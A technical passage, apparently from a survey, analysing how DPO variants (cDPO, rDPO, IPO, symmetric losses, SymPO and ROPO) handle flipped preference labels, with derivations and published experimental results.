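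Overestimating ε therefore has a different effect from underestimating it. If ε is too low, rDPO corrects only part of the noise, and its optimum lies between DPO's and the correct one. If ε is too high, the margins are too large, and the clearest pairs are the first to lose their finite optimum. With η = 0.2, a pair with p* = 0.95 has 23% of its recorded labels on the minority side, so it has no finite optimum at ε = 0.25. A near tie with p* = 0.55 is much less sensitive, since ε = 0.35 moves its optimum only to 0.60.

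Neither loss is fully noise-tolerant by the definition used here, because with ε fixed the optimum still changes with η. With unlimited labels on a single pair, both still rank the two responses correctly. When pairs overlap, however, cDPO can rank responses incorrectly even if the labels are clean. Smoothing clean labels at ε = 0.2 gives the same average loss as flipping 20% of them, so cDPO ranks response B above the better response A, as DPO does in the earlier example.

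The exact loss from which cDPO is derived, −log[(1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m)], has the correct optimum, although Chowdhury and colleagues rightly object that it is also a biased estimate of the DPO loss. Its average is lowest when (1 − ε)s + ε(1 − s) equals q, where s is the model's preference probability, and solving for s gives the same formula as for rDPO. The optimum moves only when the exact loss is simplified to cDPO. The exact loss also never falls below −log(1 − ε), while the rDPO loss has no lower bound.

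### When each pair has only one label

When a pair has only one label, the share of labels on the minority side is zero, so rDPO has no finite optimum for any positive ε. Its loss on the pair falls towards minus infinity as the margin grows. Plain DPO's loss also keeps falling as the margin grows, but its gradient weight shrinks, reaching 0.00005 at a margin of 10. With ε = 0.2, rDPO's weight never drops below 0.33. A network flexible enough to fit every recorded label, including the flipped ones, could lower the rDPO loss without limit. This would happen mainly by driving the probabilities of the responses labelled worse towards zero, since no response can have a probability above 1. In practice, training has to stop before that happens.

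cDPO does have a finite optimum in this case. Its gradient weight reaches zero when σ(−m) = ε, at a margin of

log((1 − ε)/ε),

which is 2.20 for ε = 0.1 and 1.39 for ε = 0.2. Beyond that point the weight is negative, and training pulls the margin back.

This cap is the main reason smoothing can help on finite data. Suppose honest annotators agree on every pair, 20% of labels flip, and a network memorises each recorded label with the same margin M. Its average loss on the uncorrupted labels is 0.8ℓ(M) + 0.2ℓ(−M). This is 0.69 before training (M = 0), 0.50 at M = 1.39, 0.82 at M = 4 and 2.0 at M = 10. Memorising with large margins is therefore worse than not training. The best margin is 1.39, which is where cDPO with ε = 0.2 stops. If the model has learned nothing about a pair except its one label, it should assign that label a probability of at most 0.8, the chance that the label is correct.

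So cDPO gives the right answer for a model that treats each label in isolation, and rDPO gives it for a model that averages over many labels on similar pairs. Fine-tuned language models do some of both, and they memorise more as they make more passes over the data.

Studies of ordinary classification found a similar divide. *Does Label Smoothing Mitigate Label Noise?* (Lukasik et al., 2020) observed that smoothing amounts to adding more symmetric noise, yet found it competitive with methods that correct the loss, and attributed this to its regularising effect. *To Smooth or Not?* (Wei et al., 2022) reported that smoothing's advantage disappears at high noise rates. It showed that several established corrections correspond to smoothing with a negative rate, as rDPO does, and argued that negative rates are more useful when noise is high because the noise has already blurred the labels and positive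 smoothing blurs them further.

### IPO and the squared loss

Another way to keep margins finite is to give them a target. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), a 2023 alternative to DPO, uses a squared loss, which can be written as (m − 1/2)². Its average on a pair is

q(m − 1/2)² + (1 − q)(m + 1/2)²,

and the minimum is at m = q − 1/2, or (1 − 2η)(p* − 1/2). Dividing by β gives the difference in log-ratios between the two responses. For a certain preference, p* = 1, that difference is 1/(2β) with clean labels and (1 − 2η)/(2β) with flips. With β = 0.1 and a flip rate of 0.2, it falls from 5 to 3.

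Uniform flips shrink every margin by the same proportion in IPO, unlike in DPO, so they do not change the order that IPO learns if the model can rescale all its margins together. Applying Natarajan and colleagues' correction to IPO raises the target from 1/2 to 1/(2(1 − 2ε)), which is equivalent to multiplying β by 1 − 2ε in the original loss. The minimum stays finite even with one label per pair. A user who already tunes β for IPO may therefore be correcting for uniform flips without knowing it.

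The squared loss sets a target margin of only 1/2 even for a preference that is certain, so the targets for overlapping pairs may be inconsistent even when the labels are clean. In the earlier four-response example, IPO puts A 0.50 above C and B 0.76 above C, so it ranks B above A even though no labels are flipped. IPO also doesn't limit the influence of a label. Its gradient weight at margin m is 1 − 2m, which is 9 at m = −4, while DPO's never exceeds 1.

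### What the error bound for rDPO requires

Unbiasedness concerns the average loss and does not determine how well a model trained on a finite dataset will perform. Chowdhury and colleagues bound the difference in true average reward between the best model and the one that rDPO learns. Up to constants, the bound is

(√κ/(γβ(1 − 2ε))) · √(d/n),

where n is the number of pairs, d is the number of parameters, and κ is smaller when the starting model's responses cover the relevant features better. The remaining term, γ, is the smallest slope of the logistic function over all the margins that the model can produce.

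Besides the linear features and good coverage mentioned earlier, the theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that flips are uniform with a known rate, and that the response pairs come from the starting model. It also assumes a limit on the size of the parameters, which rules out runaway margins. If the sampled pairs do not vary in every feature direction, the theorem's bound gains a term that shrinks only with the fourth root of n.

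The bound is weak for clear preferences because it depends on γ, which is 0.25 if all margins are near zero but 0.018 if they can reach 4. The required number of pairs grows with 1/γ², so allowing margins of 4 multiplies it by about 200, compared with 2.8 for a flip rate of 0.2. For neural networks that are not linear in their parameters, the estimation error also includes a term that does not shrink with more data. The theorem thus supports the dependence on 1 − 2ε in a simple model, but it does not guarantee that rDPO converges to the right answer when it fine-tunes a whole language model.

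### Experiments with known and unknown noise

Chowdhury and colleagues' first experiment used IMDb film reviews. The language model GPT-2 Large received the first 20 tokens of a review and had to continue it with positive sentiment. A sentiment classifier's score served as the true reward. The researchers generated four continuations per opening, kept pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, flipped each preference label with probability 0.4, and trained on 10,000 pairs.

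After 1,000 steps, rDPO had a mean score of 0.99, the same as DPO with clean labels. DPO on the noisy labels scored 0.88, cDPO 0.83 and IPO 0.82. SLiC, a method based on the hinge loss, scored 0.90. At 400 steps, noisy-label DPO had fallen to 0.72, below cDPO's 0.82, but it later recovered. When the researchers instead trained a reward model and used reinforcement learning, smoothing raised the score from 0.78 to 0.87, and the correction raised it to 0.94.

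This is a favourable setting for rDPO. The task depends largely on one feature, the filter removed close pairs, and training made only 1.6 passes over the data (1,000 steps of 16 pairs), so the model had little time to memorise it. The reported standard deviations describe variation among the generated reviews, not among training runs.

The losses also differ in step size. At the first step every margin is zero, so with ε = 0.4 the gradients point in the same direction but have weights of 0.1 for cDPO, 0.5 for DPO and 2.5 for rDPO. The DPO-family methods shared one learning rate, so under plain gradient descent rDPO's first step would be 25 times as large as cDPO's. An optimiser that rescales gradients, such as Adam, would remove most of this difference.

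The second experiment used Anthropic-HH without added noise, so nobody knew the true flip rate. The researchers tried ε from 0.1 to 0.4 for rDPO, found 0.1 best, and gave cDPO the same value. They then measured how much each method improved the starting model's win rate against the dataset's chosen responses:

| Model and judge | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, judged by Llama-2-13B-chat | 22.2% | 18.3% | 24.3% |
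| Llama-2-7B, judged by GPT-4 | 45.8% | 39.2% | 51.2% |

The methods rank in the same order in both rows, but rDPO's lead over DPO is small in the first, and neither row has error bars. Only rDPO's setting was tuned, which may have put cDPO at a disadvantage.

More recently, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) tested both methods in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, giving each the true flip rate. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback for two epochs, with three random seeds. A reward model compared the fine-tuned models' outputs with those of a model trained with DPO on clean labels, so a win rate of 50% means equal quality.

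| Flip rate | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45.9% | 43.9% | 49.4% |
| 0.2 | 41.7% | 36.6% | 46.6% |
| 0.3 | 34.5% | 29.9% | 40.0% |

rDPO recovered about 85% of the loss from noise at a flip rate of 0.1, but only about 35% at 0.3. Even the right ε therefore leaves much of the damage in place when data are limited. Smoothing made the results worse at every rate. After one epoch, the three losses had been within about a point of one another, as one would expect while margins are still small and the losses differ mainly in step size.

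Simulations by Luo and colleagues, using a linear model with known true parameters, suggest that rDPO restores the size of the margins without improving the direction of the estimated parameters. Averaged over flip rates from 0.1 to 0.4, the relative error of the estimated parameters was 0.63 for DPO and 0.41 for rDPO, but the angle between the estimated and true parameters was 0.38 for both. A version of the exact loss described above had a relative error of 0.39. With clean labels, the relative error was 0.16 for DPO, 0.31 for the exact loss and 0.45 for rDPO, so wrongly assuming a positive flip rate increased the error.

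*CompassDPO* (2026) flipped up to 30% of the labels in a safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, and found that performance declined more slowly with cDPO and rDPO than with plain DPO, although it still dropped noticeably at the higher flip rates. Differences in the amount of memorisation could explain why cDPO helped in this test and not in the earlier one, but the two tests also differ in their data, measures and training recipes.

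### Choosing ε without knowing η

In experiments with artificial flips, researchers can set ε to the true rate. Otherwise they need an estimate or a rule of thumb. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that values from 0.05 to 0.2 cover most real annotation noise. Huang, Sharma and Mao, in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, observe that users often choose smoothing rates heuristically. Their method repeatedly updates the rate using the preference labels and the model's predictions. The resulting rate is better motivated than a heuristic choice, but it does not necessarily estimate how many labels are wrong.

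Natarajan and colleagues chose their noise rates by cross-validation, keeping the values that worked best on held-out data. Chowdhury and colleagues similarly compared accuracy on part of the Anthropic test set. Accuracy can be a sound guide even if the held-out labels are noisy. Under uniform flips, a model with accuracy a on uncorrupted labels has an expected accuracy of η + (1 − 2η)a on recorded ones, so a better model still scores higher on average.

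However, this procedure does not reveal η. On a pair with unlimited labels, rDPO ranks the responses correctly for every ε below one half, so accuracy differs little between candidate values. The value 0.1 trained best in the experiment on the Anthropic data, but that is not evidence that 10% of the labels are wrong. When Yeh and colleagues relabelled a sample of the same dataset, they reversed 25% of the labels. Choosing ε by the ordinary DPO loss on held-out noisy labels would be worse, because that loss is lowest for a model that reproduces q. With enough data, this method would select ε = 0 whatever the true flip rate.

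Estimating η directly requires an assumption about something other than the noise, because the labels alone do not determine both p* and η. One option is to assume that the reward has a simple form and that some pairs are very clear. Then, as the difference in reward grows, the share of labels favouring the better response levels off at 1 − η, and the gap below 1 is the flip rate.

In *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026) fitted a reward to experts' comparisons of crystals, using an explicit model of reversed labels. They estimated that about 5% of the 3,504 training labels were reversed, yet 21% of the votes collected with those labels disagreed with a standard numerical score for the property. Someone who took the score as the truth would have set ε about four times as high.

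Estimates of this kind depend on how flexible the reward model is. If the model is too simple, the estimated errors will include correct labels for preferences it cannot represent. A model that can memorise every label will give an estimate of zero, because with one label per pair the likelihood is highest at that flip rate. Okabe and colleagues' result also comes from specialists judging band structures, so it is weak evidence about crowd workers judging chatbot answers.

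Relabelling a sample by hand does not depend on a reward model, but it measures disagreement with the new annotators, who make mistakes too. The estimate is also imprecise, because sampling error alone gives Yeh and colleagues' 25% an interval of about 18% to 32%. rDPO tolerates an underestimate of ε much better than an overestimate, so a user with that interval would do better to choose a value near or below its lower end.

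No method described here has been shown to reliably recover the flip rate of a natural language-preference dataset, which has no agreed set of correct labels to check against. A single rate may also be the wrong thing to estimate. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead estimates a separate flip probability for each pair, which requires further assumptions about what makes annotators err.

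## Symmetric losses and the price of full tolerance

rDPO needs an estimate of the flip rate, and the available estimates are poor. Symmetric losses do without one. Their optimum under uniform flips is the same at every flip rate below one half, so they are fully noise-tolerant by the definition used here. In exchange, they discard information about how strongly annotators prefer one response to another.

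### The symmetric condition

A loss is symmetric if its values at opposite margins always have the same sum:

ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) = K for every m.

Take a pair whose uncorrupted label has margin m, and flip that label with probability η. The average loss is

(1 − η)ℓ(m) + ηℓ(−m) = (1 − η)ℓ(m) + η(K − ℓ(m)) = (1 − 2η)ℓ(m) + ηK.

Averaging over all pairs shows that the noisy loss on a whole dataset is also 1 − 2η times the clean loss, plus a constant. As long as η is below one half, the model with the lowest clean loss also has the lowest noisy loss. The derivation makes no assumption about the model, so it holds for the linear models on which Long and Servedio's convex losses fail.

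The relation holds at every setting of the parameters, not only at the optimum. The average gradient on noisy labels is therefore 1 − 2η times the clean gradient, and training follows the same path on average, at one fifth the speed when η is 0.4. The random variation between batches does not shrink in proportion, so noisy labels still require more data. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that, for the straight-line loss 1 − m, the gap between a model's loss and the lowest achievable loss is 1/(1 − 2η) times as large on clean labels as on noisy ones.

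Manwani and Sastry (2011), in *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization*, established noise tolerance for the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The earlier formula for accuracy on noisy held-out labels is the same relation applied to that loss. Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2014), in *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise*, extended the proof to every non-negative loss that meets the symmetric condition, and under further conditions to flip rates that vary between examples. Van Rooyen and colleagues proved a converse, that a loss must be symmetric if noise is never to change which of two models has the lower average loss, including models that choose their scores at random. A loss that is not symmetric can still meet a weaker requirement. For example, Manwani and Sastry found that uniform noise does not reduce the accuracy of the classifier selected by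 the squared loss.

Smoothing or correcting a symmetric loss serves no purpose. Either one multiplies the loss by a positive number and adds a constant, which changes only the step size.

### The sigmoid, ramp and unhinged losses

Three symmetric losses recur in the literature. The table compares their gradient weights with DPO's.

| Loss | Formula | Weight at m = 4 | Weight at m = 0 | Weight at m = −4 |
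|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (logistic) | log(1 + e^(−m)) | 0.018 | 0.50 | 0.982 |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^m) | 0.018 | 0.25 | 0.018 |
| Ramp | max(0, min(1, (1 − m)/2)) | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Unhinged | 1 − m | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The sigmoid loss falls from 1 to 0 and is steepest at zero margin. It equals σ(−m), the probability that the model assigns to the opposite label. The ramp loss is 1 up to a margin of −1, falls linearly to 0 at a margin of 1, and stays there. The unhinged loss is the straight line discussed earlier. Its name comes from the hinge loss, which has the same slope until it reaches zero and then stays flat.

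Differentiating the symmetric condition gives ℓ′(m) = ℓ′(−m), so the weights at m and −m are always equal. A correct label and a flipped label on the same pair therefore contribute equal and opposite gradients, and the net gradient favors the correct labels because they are more numerous. Under DPO, by contrast, a flipped label on a pair with a margin of 4 has about 55 times the weight of a correct one. The equality also means that a symmetric loss can ignore labels that strongly contradict the model's predictions only if it ignores labels that strongly match them to the same extent.

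No symmetric loss is both convex and bounded below, apart from a constant. Symmetry means that ℓ(m) = K − ℓ(−m). If ℓ is convex, the right-hand side is concave, so ℓ is both convex and concave and must be a straight line. A non-constant symmetric loss is therefore either a straight line, which has no lower bound, or non-convex.

Boundedness alone does not make a loss tolerant to noise. In *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019) trained small neural networks on data in which 35% of the positive labels and 45% of the negative labels were wrong. On a spam-detection dataset, the accuracy averaged over the two classes was 84.1% with the unhinged loss, 80.9% with the sigmoid loss and 72.6% with the logistic loss. With the savage loss, which is bounded but not symmetric, it was 73.6%.

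### One-sided errors in preference labels

Nishimori and colleagues replaced the DPO loss with a symmetric loss, kept the margin, and called the method Symmetric Preference Optimization (SymPO). They wanted it to handle asymmetric noise as well, in which labels favouring the first-listed response flip at a different rate from labels favouring the second.

The argument relies on the fact that a pair can be listed in either order. Swapping the two responses reverses both the label and the sign of the reward difference, so the loss on the pair stays the same. We can therefore imagine randomising the order of every pair before training. Each response then comes first half of the time, and the two flip rates merge into one. For example, suppose half of the uncorrupted labels favour the first response. If 40% of those labels are flipped and none of the others are, randomising the order gives a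 uniform flip rate of 20%.

This works when the listing order is unrelated to the content, as when an annotator tends to pick whichever response appears first, but it fails when the errors depend on the content. Suppose that GPT-4's answer always comes first, and that a biased annotator converts 40% of the honest labels for the other answer into labels for GPT-4's. On a pair where honest annotators choose GPT-4's answer 30% of the time, the recorded labels favour it with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58. Most labels now favour the wrong answer, so a symmetric loss will learn the wrong order. Coin tosses do not help, because the bias follows GPT-4's answer to its new position. The proof averages the flip rates over all pairs, which obscures the link between errors and content. Its guarantee therefore does not cover an annotator who favours GPT-4, the case that motivates the method, even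 if the error rates are below one half.

### Why a correct ranking improves the model

A symmetric loss preserves at most the order of the responses. The result by Nishimori and colleagues that a correct ranking suffices for improvement has a short proof. The best model multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor w, which grows with the learned reward. The average of w under the reference model is 1, because the new probabilities must add up to 1. If R is the true reward, it follows that

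(average R under the new model) − (average R under the reference model) = Cov(R, w),

where the covariance is taken over the reference model's responses. When the learned reward ranks responses correctly, R and w rise together and the covariance is positive.

The improvement can be tiny or large. Suppose three responses are equally likely under the reference model and have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Multiplying their probabilities by factors of 1.02, 1.00 and 0.98 raises the average reward from 1 to 1.013, while factors of 2.90, 0.09 and 0.01 raise it to 1.96. Both sets of factors satisfy the theorem, as does DPO wherever it gets the order right.

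The guarantee that the symmetric loss produces a correct ranking assumes that the flip rate does not depend on the pair, apart from the one-sided case above. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, since annotators are more likely to mislabel similar responses than distinct ones. They also state that the guarantee applies to unlimited data and does not fully extend to finite samples.

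Another assumption is coverage, meaning that annotators have some chance of comparing every possible pair of responses. The earlier four-response example lacks coverage, because annotators compared only A with C, B with D, and D with C. Flips caused DPO to rank B above the better response A. Under the sigmoid loss, all three margins grow without limit, and the loss doesn't determine whether A or B ranks higher, even with clean labels. DPO ranks them correctly when the labels are clean because it uses the sizes of the margins.

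Now suppose annotators also compare the other three pairs, but very rarely. With unlimited data, the sigmoid loss then ranks A above B, because the margin between them has to grow too. DPO on the noisy labels still ranks B above A if the extra comparisons are rare enough. This is an advantage for the symmetric loss, but it depends on comparisons that most datasets lack. A dataset with two responses per prompt covers almost none of the possible pairs.

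The theorem also assumes that some reward function attains the lowest possible average loss. For the ramp loss, the reward functions that do so are those that give every pair a margin of at least 1 in the right direction. No reward function does so for the sigmoid loss, which keeps falling as margins grow, but the paper extends the proof to sequences of reward functions that approach the lowest value. The paper also lists the unhinged loss among the losses covered, but the ranking guarantee does not apply to it even with this extension, because its average can fall towards minus infinity while some pairs remain in the wrong order.

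### The loss of preference probabilities

If the recorded labels favour the first response with probability q, and s = σ(m) is the model's preference probability, the average sigmoid loss on the pair is

q(1 − s) + (1 − q)s = q − (2q − 1)s.

This is a straight line in s. Whenever q is above one half, the line slopes downwards, so its lowest point is at s = 1. Preferences of 51% and 99% therefore both lead to certainty, while DPO's optimal margins for them are 0.04 and 4.60.

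Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove this for every symmetric loss whose optimum has the right sign. The optimal margin is M if p* is above one half and −M if it is below, where M is the margin at which the loss is lowest, or infinity if there is no such margin. Since M is the same for every pair, p* cannot be recovered from the optimum. They point out that this rules out uses that need a measure of confidence, such as a classifier that abstains when its confidence is low. *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of these losses, repeats the warning.

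For a language model, the consequence is clearest on pairs where annotators are almost evenly divided. In the earlier example, a prompt has two possible responses, the reference model writes them equally often, and β = 0.5. If annotators split 51 to 49, the best DPO model writes the slightly more popular response 52% of the time, while the best model under the sigmoid loss always writes it. Label flips hardly change DPO's optimum on such a pair, so a symmetric loss departs most from the annotators' split on the pairs where its noise tolerance helps least.

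Chance may also determine which response the model prefers. With p* = 0.51 and a flip rate of 0.2, the recorded labels favour the first response 50.6% of the time, and nearly 28,000 labels would be needed to bring the average score two standard errors above zero. With fewer labels, the sigmoid loss may make the model certain that either response is the better one.

### Margins and the reference model

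In DPO, a finite optimal margin also keeps the trained model near the reference model, and a larger β keeps it nearer. Under the sigmoid loss, the optimal margin is infinite for every β, so β no longer determines where training ends.

On a pair with p* = 0.8 and clean labels, for instance, DPO's average push reaches zero at a margin of 1.39. The sigmoid loss still pushes the margin up there, with an average weight of 0.6 × 0.16 ≈ 0.10, but its push weakens quickly as the margin grows. If plain gradient descent could set the margin freely, moving it from 0 to 8 would take about 48 times as many steps as moving it from 0 to 4. In practice, the length of training and the learning rate probably limit the margin's growth more than β does. The two losses also differ less than their optima imply, because DPO's margins have no finite optimum either when each pair has one label and the model can memorise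 it.

Minimizing the ramp loss does not recover the preference probabilities, but the loss stops increasing the margin once it reaches 1, which corresponds to a log-ratio difference of 1/β. With β = 0.1, that difference is 10, enough to change the relative probability of two responses by a factor of about 22,000.

Charoenphakdee and colleagues proposed a convex compromise for classification, the barrier hinge loss. It is a straight line between −r and r, so it is symmetric there, and it rises steeply on either side of that range. The loss therefore penalizes excessive confidence even when the model agrees with the label. This penalty could also limit drift from the reference model, but Nishimori and colleagues did not test this loss.

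### Weak gradients and underfitting

The sigmoid loss gives a label with a margin of −4 a weight of 0.018, compared with 0.982 under DPO. This is useful if the label is wrong, but if it is right, the label does almost nothing to correct a serious mistake by the model. Under plain gradient descent with the same step size, raising a single free margin from −4 to 0 takes about 13 times as many steps with the sigmoid loss as with DPO. A factor of two comes from the sigmoid loss's smaller weight at zero, and the rest from its flat tail. Under the ramp loss, the label has no effect below a margin of −1, and only training on other pairs can raise the margin. A mixture with the DPO loss, such as the one Liang and colleagues use, still gives these pairs some weight.

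All margins are zero at the start of DPO-style training, where the sigmoid loss is steepest, so no pair begins in the flat region. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) studies classification with many classes under uniform noise, which moves a label to each wrong class equally often. The natural counterpart of the sigmoid loss in that setting is one minus the probability of the labelled class, and it can start out nearly flat. With 100 classes and equal starting probabilities, its initial weight on the labelled class's score is about 0.01, compared with 0.99 for the logistic loss. For a preference pair, the initial weights are 0.25 for the sigmoid loss and 0.50 for the logistic loss. A slow start should therefore cause much less underfitting in preference learning, and evidence from many-class image tasks may overstate the problem.

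A non-convex loss can still keep training from reaching the optimum. Suppose the reward is θ times a single feature. In three pairs, the better response has one unit more of the feature, and in a fourth it has ten units less. All labels are correct. The sigmoid loss is lowest when θ is large and positive, which orders three of the four pairs correctly and gives an average loss close to 0.25. But at θ = 0, the usual starting point, the fourth pair dominates the gradient because its feature difference is so large. Gradient descent moves to θ ≈ −0.24 and stops there, with an average loss of 0.44 and three pairs in the wrong order. DPO's optimum makes the same three errors, so the example does not favour DPO. On average, uniform label flips don't make this problem worse, because they only rescale the loss surface.

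The unhinged loss can underfit badly even though it has no flat region. Charoenphakdee and colleagues trained convolutional networks to separate odd from even handwritten digits and aeroplanes from horses. The unhinged loss, which had done well in small networks, mostly did poorly here, although it beat the other standard losses on the aeroplane task when the labels were very noisy. The researchers suggest that it may have done poorly because it has no lower limit. The barrier hinge loss performed better.

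### SymPO on handwritten digits

In their first experiment, Nishimori and colleagues used pairs of images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each image's true reward was its digit, and they generated the labels with the Bradley–Terry model. They trained a convolutional network as a reward model on 10,000 pairs for 100 epochs, with five random seeds, and measured how often it gave the larger digit the higher reward.

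| Flip rate η | Logistic | Unhinged | Ramp | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.8% | 77.7% | 92.2% | 91.2% |
| 0.1 | 80.8% | 76.9% | 89.9% | 88.9% |
| 0.2 | 73.9% | 74.0% | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| 0.3 | 66.2% | 70.0% | 82.2% | 80.9% |
| 0.4 | 58.3% | 61.6% | 70.8% | 68.8% |

At a flip rate of 0.2, the ramp and sigmoid losses have a clear advantage of about 12 to 13 points, with standard deviations between seeds below 1.5 points. They are slightly ahead even without flips, probably because about 9% of the unflipped labels already favour the smaller digit, as the Bradley–Terry model makes close comparisons uncertain. None of the losses is fully tolerant in practice. Performance with the sigmoid loss still drops by 22 points between no flips and a flip rate of 0.4, while the theory for unlimited data predicts no change. With 10,000 pairs and 100 passes over them, the network can memorise flipped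 labels under any of these losses.

The unhinged loss may have scored low on clean labels because its optimum gives images only two distinct rewards. The average loss is linear in each image's reward, and the researchers limited rewards to the range from −20 to 20, so the optimum puts every image at one end of that range. Digits from 5 to 9 win more often than they lose and get a reward of 20, while digits from 0 to 4 get −20. Such a model correctly orders the 56% of pairs whose digits come from different halves and is at chance on the other 44%. Its expected accuracy is 77.8%, almost exactly the reported 77.7%. The close match may be partly luck, since a real network would not reach this optimum perfectly. If this explanation is right, longer training would not have helped.

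### SymPO on language models

The second experiment fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 20,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH and separately on 20,000 from UltraFeedback Binarized. Training lasted one epoch with β = 0.1. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each model's response or a reference response was more helpful, on 1,024 test prompts.

| Loss | HH, no added flips | HH, η = 0.2 | HH, η = 0.4 | UltraFeedback, no added flips | UltraFeedback, η = 0.2 | UltraFeedback, η = 0.4 |
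|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5% | 81.8% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 58.3% | 55.5% |
| rDPO | 84.4% | 81.6% | 79.7% | 60.4% | 58.1% | 55.2% |
| Ramp | 85.5% | 85.1% | 79.7% | 61.2% | 62.1% | 59.5% |
| Sigmoid | 85.8% | 84.4% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 63.5% | 60.7% |

The sigmoid loss beats DPO in every column, by 1.3 to 2.6 points on Anthropic-HH and by 3.0 to 5.2 on UltraFeedback. These gaps are much smaller than those on the digits. The ramp loss's advantage on Anthropic-HH disappears at a flip rate of 0.4.

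The sigmoid loss was already ahead without added noise, so only part of its lead reflects tolerance to that noise. When the rate of added flips rose from 0 to 0.4, DPO fell 4.8 points on UltraFeedback and the sigmoid loss fell 2.6, a difference of about two points. On Anthropic-HH, they fell 4.9 and 3.7 points, a difference of about one. Noise already in the datasets could explain some of the initial lead, but so could the sigmoid loss's smaller starting weight, since all methods shared one learning rate.

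The reported standard deviations, mostly between 1 and 2 points, come from ten rounds of generating responses, not from repeated training. They leave out the variation between training runs, which could matter for gaps of this size. The choice of test prompts adds up to 1.5 points of uncertainty to each win rate.

One epoch on 20,000 pairs is also a mild test. DPO lost fewer than five points when 40% of the labels were flipped, so another loss had little room to improve on it. In the experiments by Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, differences between DPO, cDPO and rDPO appeared only in the second epoch. The rDPO formula in the appendix by Nishimori and colleagues adds the loss on the opposite label, whereas the correction subtracts it. If their code followed that formula, the rDPO row shows results for a rescaled cDPO and provides no evidence about the correction.

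## Mixing a tolerant loss with the DPO loss

The sigmoid loss fully tolerates uniform flips, but it pushes the model to treat every preference as certain. It also gives almost no weight to a label that the model strongly contradicts, even if the label is right. ROPO (robust preference optimisation) tries to limit both drawbacks by adding a small amount of the DPO loss. *Robust Preference Optimization with Provable Noise Tolerance for LLMs* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the ROPO paper, proves that the sigmoid part tolerates noise, but the method trains with the mixture, which tolerates it only partly. The full method also discards suspicious pairs and generates replacements, so its main results do not measure the effect of the loss alone.

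### Building the loss from its gradient weight

Liang and colleagues first choose how much weight each pair should have, then work back to the loss. Their weight is

w(m) = C · σ(−m) · (1 + ασ(m)), where C = 4α/(1 + α)².

The factor σ(−m) is DPO's weight. The bracket multiplies it by almost 1 + α when the model strongly agrees with the label, and by almost 1 when the model strongly disagrees. The constant C sets the largest possible weight to 1 when α is at least 1.

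Since the weight is the negative slope of the loss, integrating it recovers the loss. The term σ(−m) integrates to the DPO loss ℓ(m), and σ(m)σ(−m) integrates to the sigmoid loss σ(−m). The result is

L(m) = C · [ℓ(m) + ασ(−m)].

In the main experiments α is 14, so the sigmoid loss has 14 times the coefficient of the DPO loss. The weights are then:

| Margin m | DPO | Sigmoid | ROPO, α = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
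| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| far below −4 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

ROPO's weight peaks at a margin of about −0.14, then falls as the model's disagreement with the label grows. It levels off at C, which is 0.25, rather than falling to zero, so the loss is not redescending. On a pair where the model favours one response by a margin of 4, a flipped label has about 5 times the weight of a correct one, compared with 55 times under DPO and equal weight under the sigmoid loss. The weight falls only if α is above 1. Otherwise it keeps rising with disagreement, as it does in DPO.

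### Why keep a DPO part

Liang and colleagues worried that the sigmoid loss alone might hold back a model trained on clean data, where labels that contradict the model are worth learning from. Adding the DPO loss does reduce this problem. Suppose plain gradient descent adjusts a single margin directly, raising it from −4 to 0. If the losses are scaled to have equal weights at a margin of zero, where training starts, the sigmoid loss takes about 6 times as many steps as DPO, and the mixture takes about 3 times as many.

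They also argue that DPO leads to "softer" preference probabilities, which might keep a model from discriminating against minorities. The mixture offers much less of this protection than DPO. In the earlier example with two possible responses, if annotators split 55 to 45, the best DPO model writes the less popular response 40% of the time, compared with 7% under ROPO with α = 14 and zero under the sigmoid loss alone.

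### The optimum of the mixture

As before, q is the probability that a recorded label favours the first response, and s = σ(m) is the model's preference probability. The average loss on the pair, leaving out the constant C, is

−q log s − (1 − q) log(1 − s) + α[q − (2q − 1)s].

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero and multiplying by s(1 − s) gives

s − q = α(2q − 1)s(1 − s).

The average loss is convex in s, so this equation has only one solution between 0 and 1. When q is above one half, the right-hand side is positive, so s is larger than q. With unlimited labels on a single pair, the mixture therefore keeps the order but exaggerates the preference. The next table shows the optimal s for a pair with p* = 0.8.

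| α | No flips | η = 0.2 | η = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (DPO loss alone) | 0.800 | 0.680 | 0.560 |
| 1 | 0.869 | 0.748 | 0.589 |
| 6 | 0.955 | 0.891 | 0.709 |
| 14 | 0.978 | 0.944 | 0.814 |
| 30 | 0.989 | 0.972 | 0.896 |
| Sigmoid loss alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The optimum still depends on the flip rate for every finite α, so the mixture is not fully noise-tolerant. At α = 14, a flip rate of 0.2 moves the probability by 0.034, against 0.12 for DPO, but even without flips the model is overconfident by 0.178. Raising α reduces the movement but increases the overconfidence. At α = 1, the model is already overconfident, yet the probability moves by 0.121, no less than with DPO.

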